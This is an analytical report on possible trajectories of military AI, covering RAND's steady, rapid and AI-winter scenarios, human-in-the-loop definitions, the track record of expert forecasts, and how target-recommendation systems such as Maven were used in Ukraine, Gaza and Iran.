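# Trajectories of Military AI Development and Their Ethical Implications

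## What are the three trajectories, and what does each imply for ethics?

Military AI is the use by armed forces, for any purpose, of computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. These tasks range from logistics and intelligence analysis to target selection. The practice dates back to at least the late 1980s, when the United States developed a program called DART to plan the transport of troops and supplies. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper by a Harvard study group, puts the turning point in 2017, when the Pentagon set up a team to bring machine learning into its work and China published a national plan for AI. Militaries now use AI to sift surveillance footage, forecast when equipment will need maintenance, run war games, defend networks and guide weapons.

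Nobody knows how fast AI will develop or how fast armed forces will adopt it. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux et al., 2020), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, describes three possible paths: steady progress, rapid development, and a stall, or "AI winter". It argues that the urgency of the ethical questions would differ on each path. That argument depends on what kinds of system are involved and how much people still decide, so those matters come first.

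### A system that advises and a weapon that selects

A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. The best-known American example, Maven, began in April 2017 as Project Maven, an effort to use computer vision to analyse the drone video that the Pentagon was collecting every day. Google helped to build it, then declined to renew the contract after thousands of its employees protested. The software company Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence from many sources for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against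 Iran. The figure comes from an official praising the system, and it does not show how many of those targets the software proposed or how closely anyone checked them.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A probable example is the small winged Russian drone that crashed into a wall in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 while heading for a petrol station. The debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that the Russian military had programmed in only the approximate destination, and that on arrival the onboard software looked for objects such as propane tanks and steered towards them without a pilot. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian account of an investigation by The New York Times, adds that both sides had used AI in drones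 before, but only to hit a target that an operator had picked.

The claim comes from one side in a war, and the Nvidia chip in the wreckage does not prove it, since such chips are sold freely in shops and have many uses. The better evidence is the unencrypted data that Ukrainian analysts recovered from unexploded drones. They worked out from the code which types of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack.

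Morgan and colleagues warned against assuming that software is safe because it only advises. As recommendations move up the military hierarchy, a senior officer may mistake one that came from an algorithm for the judgement of his staff. People then order and carry out the strike, although the choice of target came largely from a machine.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop". The loop is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of combat, in which a fighter observes, orients, decides and acts, and tries to finish the cycle before the enemy does. The ethically important step is the decision to attack. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon may find and track targets by itself but cannot attack until a person approves. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out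 of the loop* when nobody can intervene.

The Pentagon mainly distinguishes between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows that the definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so it covers both the "on" and the "out" positions. A weapon with a human in the loop is roughly what the Pentagon calls semi-autonomous, one that attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

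The US directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The US government has deliberately left that phrase vague, reasoning that the right level varies with the situation. US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often say it does.

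The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which scatter for cover before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that a human selected. Morgan and colleagues also noted that a software update, or merely a change of procedure, may be enough to move a weapon from one category to another, and that a supervisor who cannot react in time is only nominally on the loop.

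The law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, applies whatever the human position. Three principles of this law, also called international humanitarian law, recur in arguments about military AI. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to their military value. Precaution requires attackers to take steps to spare civilians. The Pentagon interprets these duties as binding people, not weapons, so someone must be able to carry them out. That may become harder as machines get faster and forces deploy more of them, which is why the pace of development might matter to ethics.

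### RAND's three paths

Morgan and colleagues did their research between October 2017 and September 2018, drawing on the literature, interviews with 29 experts and a survey of the American public. They delivered their report to the Air Force in October 2018, but it was not approved for public release until March 2020. They warned in the preface that the text was no longer current by then, because new organisations had formed and governments had taken important steps. The report also predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and the large language models that came into wide use in the 2020s.

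The experts did not agree on a timeline for AI or on which military uses would advance first. The paper offers three scenarios instead of a forecast.

On the rapid path, AI makes major advances in object recognition, decision support, cybersecurity and other military tasks, and armed forces around the world rush to adopt them. Autonomous systems play an outsized part in war, and action speeds up, possibly beyond what humans can direct or restrain. All the risks that the authors identify then become "of utmost concern", and governments and others must act quickly against the most extreme ones.

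In the AI winter trajectory, the field hits technical obstacles and enthusiasm and funding decline, as has happened before, followed by a long stagnation. The ethics of war then stay much as they were. The authors thought autonomous machines would not further complicate the existing ethical questions, because humans would remain in control of the fighting, but they did not regard those questions as trivial.

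They judged steady progress to be the most likely path. In this scenario, capabilities advance across a range of applications and armed forces adopt them. New ethical questions arise slowly enough that "deliberate attention can potentially mitigate the most extreme risks", and there is time to work out how to keep a meaningful human role in controlling these systems.

The paper assigns no probabilities to the three paths and doesn't say how fast steady progress must be to count as rapid, so two people could classify the same year differently. On the steady path, it expects there to be time for safeguards "if U.S. leaders are proactive", so a good outcome depends on what governments do with the time as well as on how much they have. The paper also says that a winter would leave ethics much the same as in 2018, when no fully autonomous weapon was known to have figured in an atrocity. If the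 Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone in Zaporizhzhia, that has changed, and a winter that began now would not preserve the conditions the paper described.

Morgan and colleagues divide the risks that grow or shrink along these paths into ethical, operational and strategic ones. Ethical risks, which they group with legal ones, concern the treatment of people and the responsibility for it. One example is the accountability gap that arises when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people and the commander, the programmer and the tester can each plausibly say that the choice was not theirs. Operational risks concern systems that fail to work as their users intend, or users who misjudge them. They cite a study of friendly-fire incidents during the Iraq war that began in 2003, which found that operators "trusting the system without question" was a major factor. Strategic risks concern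 peace and stability between states. If AI could locate all of a country's nuclear launchers, an enemy might hope to destroy them without suffering retaliation, and the mere fear of this might tempt the threatened country to fire first.

Morgan and colleagues concede that many risks fit more than one heading. In the friendly-fire case, for example, an operator's excessive trust in a machine is an operational problem that quickly becomes an ethical one. The headings are still useful, because a government that cares little about human dignity may care a great deal about weapons that malfunction. They thought this was true of China and Russia, and saw it as a basis for cooperation.

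### Capability, fielding and use

The claim that military AI is advancing quickly may refer to any of three trajectories, which need not move together. *Capability* means that a system works, *fielding* means that an armed force has it in service, and *use* means that the force relies on it in operations.

The American company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and the company says they can complete a whole mission with an operator only supervising. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that an operator made the final decision on each attack, so the drones were deliberately used with less autonomy than they were capable of. This kind of capability is not new. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, and arguably met the Pentagon's current definition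 of an autonomous weapon about two decades before the Pentagon wrote it.

Maven shows a different pattern. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that, seven years after the project began, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. The campaign against Iran followed, and the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official told the conference that Harper covered. The deputy defense secretary did not order officials to make Maven a formal program of record, the status that gives a system a settled place in the Pentagon's plans and budgets, until March 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system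 to all of its commands in October. These numbers measure access more than reliance, because an officer with an account may consult the system hourly or hardly ever.

Such gaps have ordinary causes. Commercial companies lead the development of AI, but the Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and the same official named the shortage of secure computing power as one of its biggest challenges. A breakthrough in a private laboratory may therefore take a long time to reach a military headquarters. War can also greatly increase the use of software that has existed for years.

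The distinction reveals an ambiguity in the framework. Morgan and colleagues reported that experts expected a steady increase in the integration of AI into military systems, which is fielding. Their rapid path, however, starts from capability and assumes that armed forces will then rush to adopt it. The same few years could be rapid by one measure and steady by the other. For ethics, use is the most direct measure, because people die when a force relies on a system. Fielding also matters, because it may take little to switch a weapon already in service to a more autonomous mode.

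The rapid path in Morgan and colleagues' study requires software to get much better, soon, at recognising objects, advising commanders and attacking or defending networks. It also requires armed forces to be in a hurry to have that software. It does not require machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human beings, though discussions of fast AI progress often focus on them. The study left out superintelligence because Morgan and colleagues did not expect it within the 10 to 15 years they were considering, a period that ends between 2028 and 2033.

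That leaves four claims that evidence can support or undermine. The first is that steady progress is the most probable course. The others are that rapid development demands quick action against extreme risks, that an AI winter leaves the ethics of war roughly where they stood, and that steady progress leaves time to think. Any of these could be wrong while the others hold. Progress might be as steady as the authors expected and still leave too little time, if rules take longer to write than weapons take to develop.

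## What have experts forecast, and how good is their record?

Morgan and colleagues forecast that steady progress was the most likely path for military AI, based partly on interviews with experts who disagreed widely about what AI is and when it would matter. Other forecasters have since estimated when much more general AI will arrive, and researchers have compared old predictions about military technology with what happened. Experts are fairly good at predicting whether a technology will arrive but poor at predicting when, and timing is the main difference between the three paths.

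### The RAND interviews

Morgan and colleagues interviewed 24 people with established expertise in AI or in Chinese or Russian military affairs, using a common set of questions. They later spoke informally to five more, whose answers they left out of the statistics. Seventeen of the 24 specialized in AI, nine had government experience and seven had military experience. Interviews lasted up to an hour, and the team let people talk at length about topics they had strong views on, so not everyone answered every question.

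Each expert defined AI somewhat differently, and when asked what time frame they had in mind, they gave answers ranging from 0 to 30 years. One person might therefore have been describing software already in service while another described machines of the late 2040s. The answers varied so much that Morgan and colleagues gave up on more advanced statistics.

The experts mentioned faster decisions more often than any other benefit, 13 times. The risk they mentioned most, seven times, was making decisions too fast. On ethics, 11 responses concerned machines making decisions that a person should make, and nine concerned people trusting machines too much. Three experts worried less about defensive systems, but four saw no clear distinction between defence and attack.

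To find out whether these answers formed a pattern, the team calculated Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that psychologists use to check whether the items in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Suppose a researcher splits a list of benefits into two halves and counts how many from each half every expert mentioned. If the experts who named many from one half also named many from the other, the two counts correlate. Alpha is in effect the average of that correlation over every possible split. It is close to 1 when the items go together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In its standardised form, for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them,

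α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Alpha was 0.75 for benefits, which researchers usually consider acceptable, and 0.13 for risks. On a ten-item list, those values would mean average correlations between items of about 0.23 for benefits and 0.015, or practically zero, for risks.

Morgan and colleagues concluded that the 24 experts, 23 of them men, treated the benefits as more or less interchangeable. But knowing that an expert had mentioned one risk was little help in predicting which others he or she would mention. A further analysis sorted the risks into three loose groups: dangerous errors and vulnerabilities, a greater chance of war, and overconfidence in the machine's output. Together they accounted for less than half of the variation.

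Alpha does not measure whether the experts agreed with one another or were right. It may also partly reflect talkativeness, since someone who speaks at length about benefits will probably name more of them. A sample of 24 people is also very small for this kind of analysis. Still, the low alpha for risks is relevant to the RAND framework, which treats the risks as growing together on the rapid path. The experts did not seem to group the risks together. For example, someone who fears that an enemy will deceive a targeting system may have no particular view on arms races.

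Only five experts answered the question closest to the three paths, when AI would present a serious ethical dilemma. One said it already did, three said it would in five to ten years, and one said it would take more than 15. The five-to-ten-year forecasts cover about 2022 to 2028, which includes the drone crash in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. But the interviewers had not defined a serious dilemma, so we can't be certain whether those three experts were right.

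Five answers are enough to show that informed opinion was divided, but they are almost no help in estimating how common each view was. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of all experts who would have said "five to ten years" could plausibly lie anywhere from about 15% to 95%. None of the five said "never", but if four in ten experts held that view, a random group of five would include none of them about one time in 13. In fact, the researchers chose whom to invite, partly on suggestions from their client, and their script offered "now, in 5 years, in 10 years, never" as possible answers.

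The script also had no question about whether steady progress, rapid development or a winter was most likely. The authors ranked the three paths by their own judgement, informed by the interviews and the literature, rather than by counting expert opinions.

### Why experts disagree

The problems that Morgan and colleagues met in 2018 remain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a later RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the study's text, and the human researchers directed the work and checked the sources.

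Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when many people use it and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Military forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster could date the arrival of autonomous weapons to Israel's Harpy drone in the early 1990s, or to the point, perhaps still in the future, when armies depend on them.

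Some of the disagreement is real, however. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to three questions:

- Will today's methods reach AGI if companies simply add more computing power and data, or does AGI require new ideas?
- Once very capable systems exist, how quickly will organisations adopt them?
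- If AI can do AI research, will progress speed up so much that outsiders have no time to react?

The second question matters especially for armed forces, where slow procurement can separate an invention from its use by many years.

Experts still disagree when questions are worded precisely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. One question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less.

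### When do forecasters expect general AI?

Published forecasts of when general AI will arrive range from the next few years to the next century. The table below includes figures that Sarma and colleagues took from two surveys of AI researchers and from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. It also draws on two other sources. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, covers a survey of the institute's panel in April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at predictions a group of people made about 2025.

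| Who made the forecast | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users, early 2026 | AGI, on the site's own criteria | About 2033 |
| Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
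| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

The researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The survey that produced the 2047 figure appeared in a journal only in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023, before most of the progress that now shapes the debate.

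The definitions are also inconsistent. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is a much lower standard. In the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in wording and to the fact that full automation requires businesses to adopt the technology as well as engineers to build it. Even with the same definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The Metaculus date is early partly because the site needs checkable criteria, which tend to be easier to meet.

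The 2026 panel counted a system as AGI only if it was commercially available and outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. The two answers together imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so the date by which the experts would consider AGI more likely than not is after 2050. Even assuming that AGI arrives this century, they were unsure when, giving a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

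An older finding is a reason for caution about all of these dates. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose work Sarma and colleagues cite, found that forecasters tend to place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they are asked. The medians given in 2023 (2047) and 2026 (2050) were both 24 years away. This may be a coincidence, since the groups and definitions differed, but it is what one would expect if people were reporting a general sense that AGI is a generation off.

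Some forecasters revise their dates every few months. The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, changed his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update from November, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

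A government that had planned around this group's dates would have had to redo its plans several times in a year, although it is good practice to revise forecasts in response to evidence. Sarma and colleagues regard the general movement towards earlier dates over the past five years as strong evidence, but give little weight to any particular year. They also largely assume that investment and progress will continue, and don't explore the possibility of another AI winter in depth.

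### Forecasts of military AI in particular

None of these surveys asked when armed forces would field or rely on AI. *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), by Favaro, Renic and Kühn of the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, came closer. In autumn 2021 they asked 30 experts about twelve emerging military technologies in the United States, Russia and China. Four of the twelve were uses of AI: intelligence and command, weapons, cyber operations, and information warfare.

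The experts rated how ready each technology was in 2021 and would be in 2030 and 2040. They used a nine-point scale that runs from observing basic principles to having a system proven in operations, and the top three levels count as deployment. On average, they expected all twelve technologies to be deployable in all three countries by 2040. They also expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to weaken both nuclear stability and respect for humanitarian principles. They were more hopeful about AI in intelligence and command, where better information might make a crisis less dangerous, but they still expected it to harm humanitarian principles.

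This is useful evidence that specialists did not expect military AI to fail, but it does little to distinguish steady progress from rapid development, since either could produce deployable systems by 2040. The scale is also ambiguous. Its levels describe how mature a technology is, but the experts were told that the score referred to the technology's "adoption and application" by a country's armed forces. An expert who thought that a weapon worked but that no army would buy it could have scored it high or low. The answers also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which gave both sides an urgent reason to use drones and software.

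### How the forecasts of the 1990s turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the deadline passes, but some older predictions about military technology have already reached their target dates. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined what writers in the 1990s expected of warfare in 2020. Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory.

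They took their forecasts from five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project, and a novel by the Army intelligence officer Ralph Peters. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technologies, and anything too vague to judge. They also removed the caveats, so that "X may be possible if research goes well" became "X will be available by 2020". This produced 81 statements, including one that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets.

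Ten senior Army scientists then judged the statements that fell within their expertise, making 637 assessments in all. A statement counted as entirely true if, in any technologically developed country, the system it described had passed its tests as a finished product, was on sale, or was in operational use, even experimentally. Partly correct statements received partial credit. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti gave more weight to those who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

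The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Sixty-six of the 81 statements, or 81%, were at least half true. Kott and Perconti also used a generous measure that credited statements for pointing to a promising line of research, even if the system did not exist yet. By that measure, 89% were correct.

Forecasts about information technology were much more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. The 38 statements about sensors, cyber and electronic warfare, and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. Sensors scored 0.95, while weapons aimed at targets in direct view scored 0.50. The gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Favaro and colleagues cite the study but reverse this result, reporting that the physical forecasts were more accurate. Kott and Perconti did not know the reason for the gap, but they mention an earlier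 study that found a similar pattern in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Its author suggested that computers had already been getting steadily cheaper and better by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, used these results to argue that armed forces should forecast more systematically. He also described a long-run trend in weapons from bows to tanks, in which a measure of the energy a weapon can direct at a target, relative to its own weight, has doubled about every 15 years since the 1830s. In his account, disruptive inventions keep such a trend going by replacing each technology as it levels off. A breakthrough in military AI would therefore not prove by itself that the world had left the steady path.

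The score of 0.76 has several weaknesses. Some forecasts were easy to get right, such as the wide use of computers on battlefields. Others contradicted each other. O'Hanlon expected no ground or air platform to have laser weapons, while two other sources expected aircraft lasers that could destroy other aircraft. The average score would not have helped a planner in 2000 decide which to believe. The study also appeared two years before the forecasts fell due.

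Kott and Perconti themselves saw a more serious problem in counting only predictions that people had made. They did not look for important technologies that nobody had foreseen. Forecasters could therefore score perfectly on this test and still leave an army unprepared for a weapon that could defeat it.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) applied a stricter rule to predictions of many kinds of technology and found a much lower success rate. According to Kott and Perconti, a prediction succeeded only if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the stated year. For example, a prediction made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. By this standard, about 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further ahead did.

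The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by a deadline, so a forecast still counted as a success if the technology arrived ten years early. Fye and colleagues would have counted that forecast as a failure. They also found that methods based on expert judgement produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate about timing. The errors had no consistent direction, so a planner cannot correct for them by assuming that everything will take longer.

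### Does the record carry over to AI?

There are good reasons to think that some of this record carries over to AI. AI is an information technology, the category in which the forecasters of the 1990s did best. Fye and colleagues also found that predictions about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why. Several of the 1990s forecasts describe what people now call military AI: guns that find a target and fire automatically, sensors that recognise targets on board, and commanders who order attacks by clicking on icons, which is close to how the Maven Smart System works. If the old pattern holds, forecasts about software that advises commanders deserve more trust than forecasts about robot vehicles.

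However, Kott and Perconti deliberately scored only whether a predicted technology became available. They reasoned that a weapon's spread depends as much on politics and war as on technology, and should be forecast separately. Their result therefore supports predictions about capability, but it gives no reason to trust predictions about the developments that matter most for ethics, namely that armies will rely on a system or let it attack without approval.

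Forecasts specific to AI have a shorter and more mixed record. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term risks and some nearer events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. For the AI advances that did occur, however, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% from the subject experts, according to the Longterm Wiki's entry on the Forecasting Research Institute. These averages leave out the advances that did not occur, so the low figures do not by themselves show that either group forecast badly. Someone who gives each of four events a 25% chance has judged the odds well if one of them happens.

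Later surveys give clearer evidence that experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from results published soon after the survey closed that the experts were substantially underestimating progress.

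Much the same happened in the spring 2026 survey. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that an AI system can complete 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the amount that experts had expected over eight months.

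Forecasters have not always been too cautious. According to the AI Futures Project, participants in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmark scores, underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

Good short-term forecasts do not show whose long-term view is correct. The research group Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well. They could agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about what such scores would lead to, which is the disagreement that separates a rapid path from a steady one.

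For the three trajectories, experts' weakness in predicting timing matters more than their strength in predicting direction. Morgan and colleagues looked 10 to 15 years ahead. If an expert had predicted in 2018 that armies would rely on autonomous weapons by 2033, the rule that Fye and colleagues used would count the prediction as a success if this happened between mid-2028 and mid-2037. Most forecasts that far ahead fail even this generous test, and those that pass still leave governments unsure, by as much as nine years, how long they have to agree on rules.

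## Which military uses of AI matured first?

The experts Morgan and colleagues interviewed disagreed about which military uses of AI would advance fastest. To prompt discussion, the researchers had written ten short scenarios. One described a program that locates enemy hideouts and recommends a strike. Others involved a missile that hunts for radars, a robot guarding a checkpoint, swarms of armed drones, a cyber weapon and convoys of delivery drones.

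By late 2026, software that recommends targets was the most mature military use of AI. US forces relied on it in the war against Iran, and Israel had used it in Gaza. Terminal guidance, software that steers a drone or missile through the last part of its flight, was second, and both sides use it in Ukraine. Drones that choose their own targets had only reached combat trials, and most of the other machines in the scenarios were less developed.

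The Harpy drone and automated air defences are decades older, but they respond to signals that are hard to mistake, such as a radar beam or an object approaching at high speed. The newer systems have to recognise a truck in a field or help judge whether a building has a military use.

| Use | Does it work? | Is it in service? | Do forces rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image analysis and target recommendation | Yes, but error rates are secret | Yes | Yes, in Gaza and Iran |
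| Drone terminal guidance | Yes, once a pilot has marked a target | Yes, in Ukraine and Russia | Yes, though its share of attacks is unknown |
| Language models for staff work | Yes, for drafting and summarising | Yes | To some extent |
| Drones that choose their own targets | Not dependably | Combat trials only | No |
| AI in cyber operations | Probably | Secret | Secret |
| Swarms that coordinate themselves | In limited forms | Little sign of it | No |
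| Uncrewed aircraft that fight alongside piloted ones | In development | Not as of late 2025 | No |
| Ground robots | Yes, with a remote operator | Yes, with a remote operator | Not as autonomous machines |

### From drone video to target lists

Project Maven used convolutional neural networks to find objects in drone video, according to the Belfer Center. These programs learn to recognise objects from large numbers of images in which people have labelled them. For each frame, such a network typically produces a box around anything it detects, a label such as "truck", and a score for how strong the match is. Users set the minimum score a detection needs to appear on the screen. Raising this threshold reduces false alarms but also hides more real targets.

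Software that recommends targets has to combine object detection with other information, such as satellite images, intercepted messages and records of what stands on the site, because detecting a truck does not show whether it is military or civilian. An officer then decides whether to attack. If one of the records is out of date, a correct detection can still lead to a wrong recommendation.

Maven's recognition software went from training algorithms to live use in under a year, according to Kreps (2025) in *AI on the Frontline*. Finding a permanent home for it took much longer. In October 2022 the Pentagon was still dividing up the project, and an official blamed Congress for delaying the transition (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). By 2025, according to Harper, the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on the Maven contract to more than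 $1 billion. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make the system a program of record by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year.

Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He also said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military had used to analyse data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

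The replacement of older systems is better evidence that officers rely on Maven than the number of accounts is, because officers who no longer have their old tools must use the new one. However, Stanley has an interest in presenting Maven as indispensable.

Other armed forces have followed. The Belfer Center describes Maven as a flagship of NATO's intelligence and surveillance programme. It also reports that Ukraine used another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence, which helped its forces aim long-range strikes during the liberation of Kherson. Ukraine added automated target recognition to its own battlefield system, Delta, while units were already using it in combat. Kreps writes that Delta's developers could deliver updates in days instead of months.

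This speed has made practice uneven. According to Kreps, NATO officials have acknowledged that member states apply different confidence thresholds and rules to their AI systems. One ally might therefore fire on a detection that another would hold for a person to review.

It is less clear that target recommendation protects civilians, as its supporters hope. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, examined US strikes in Somalia from the period when Maven was new. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that civilian harm increased when the US introduced AI into its targeting there, and that the analysis found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that better image analysis by itself makes strikes safer, but it doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, since the number of strikes and the rules for approving them can change too.

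### Gaza and Iran

Israel used two targeting systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommended buildings and other sites, while Lavender listed suspected militants. Kreps writes that the systems produced recommendations on an unprecedented scale and raised concerns about bias and mistaken identity. Much of the public detail about Lavender comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to journalists. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists.

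The Belfer Center's white paper states that the systems draw on satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage, and describes the result as "high-precision targeting". Kreps, writing in the same month, says that public reporting does not establish what data the Gospel uses, and that experts have only suggested likely sources. Her caution seems right, and neither work gives the error rates needed to call the targeting precise.

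More is known, partly from officials, about American operations against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited an AI tool with having "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). Like Stanley's figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, these statements show that US forces used AI widely, but not how many of the targets the software proposed.

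Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post's report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks in part to AI. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a similar figure and says the Maven software helped. If both this number and Stanley's are right, US forces struck an average of about 324 targets a day over the remaining 37 days, about a third of the first day's total. Planners can spend months preparing an opening attack on fixed sites, so the first-day figure may reflect long preparation as much as fast software.

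Finding targets eventually stopped being the main difficulty. According to LaPorta's *Military personnel told last month to stop calling Iran conflict*, the Pentagon says that Operation Epic Fury ended on 5 May, but operations against Iran continued. By July, Cooper had told officials in Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to Axios sources that O'Connor cites. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in November. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Target recommendation can therefore be mature, in that it does what its designers intended, without winning a war.

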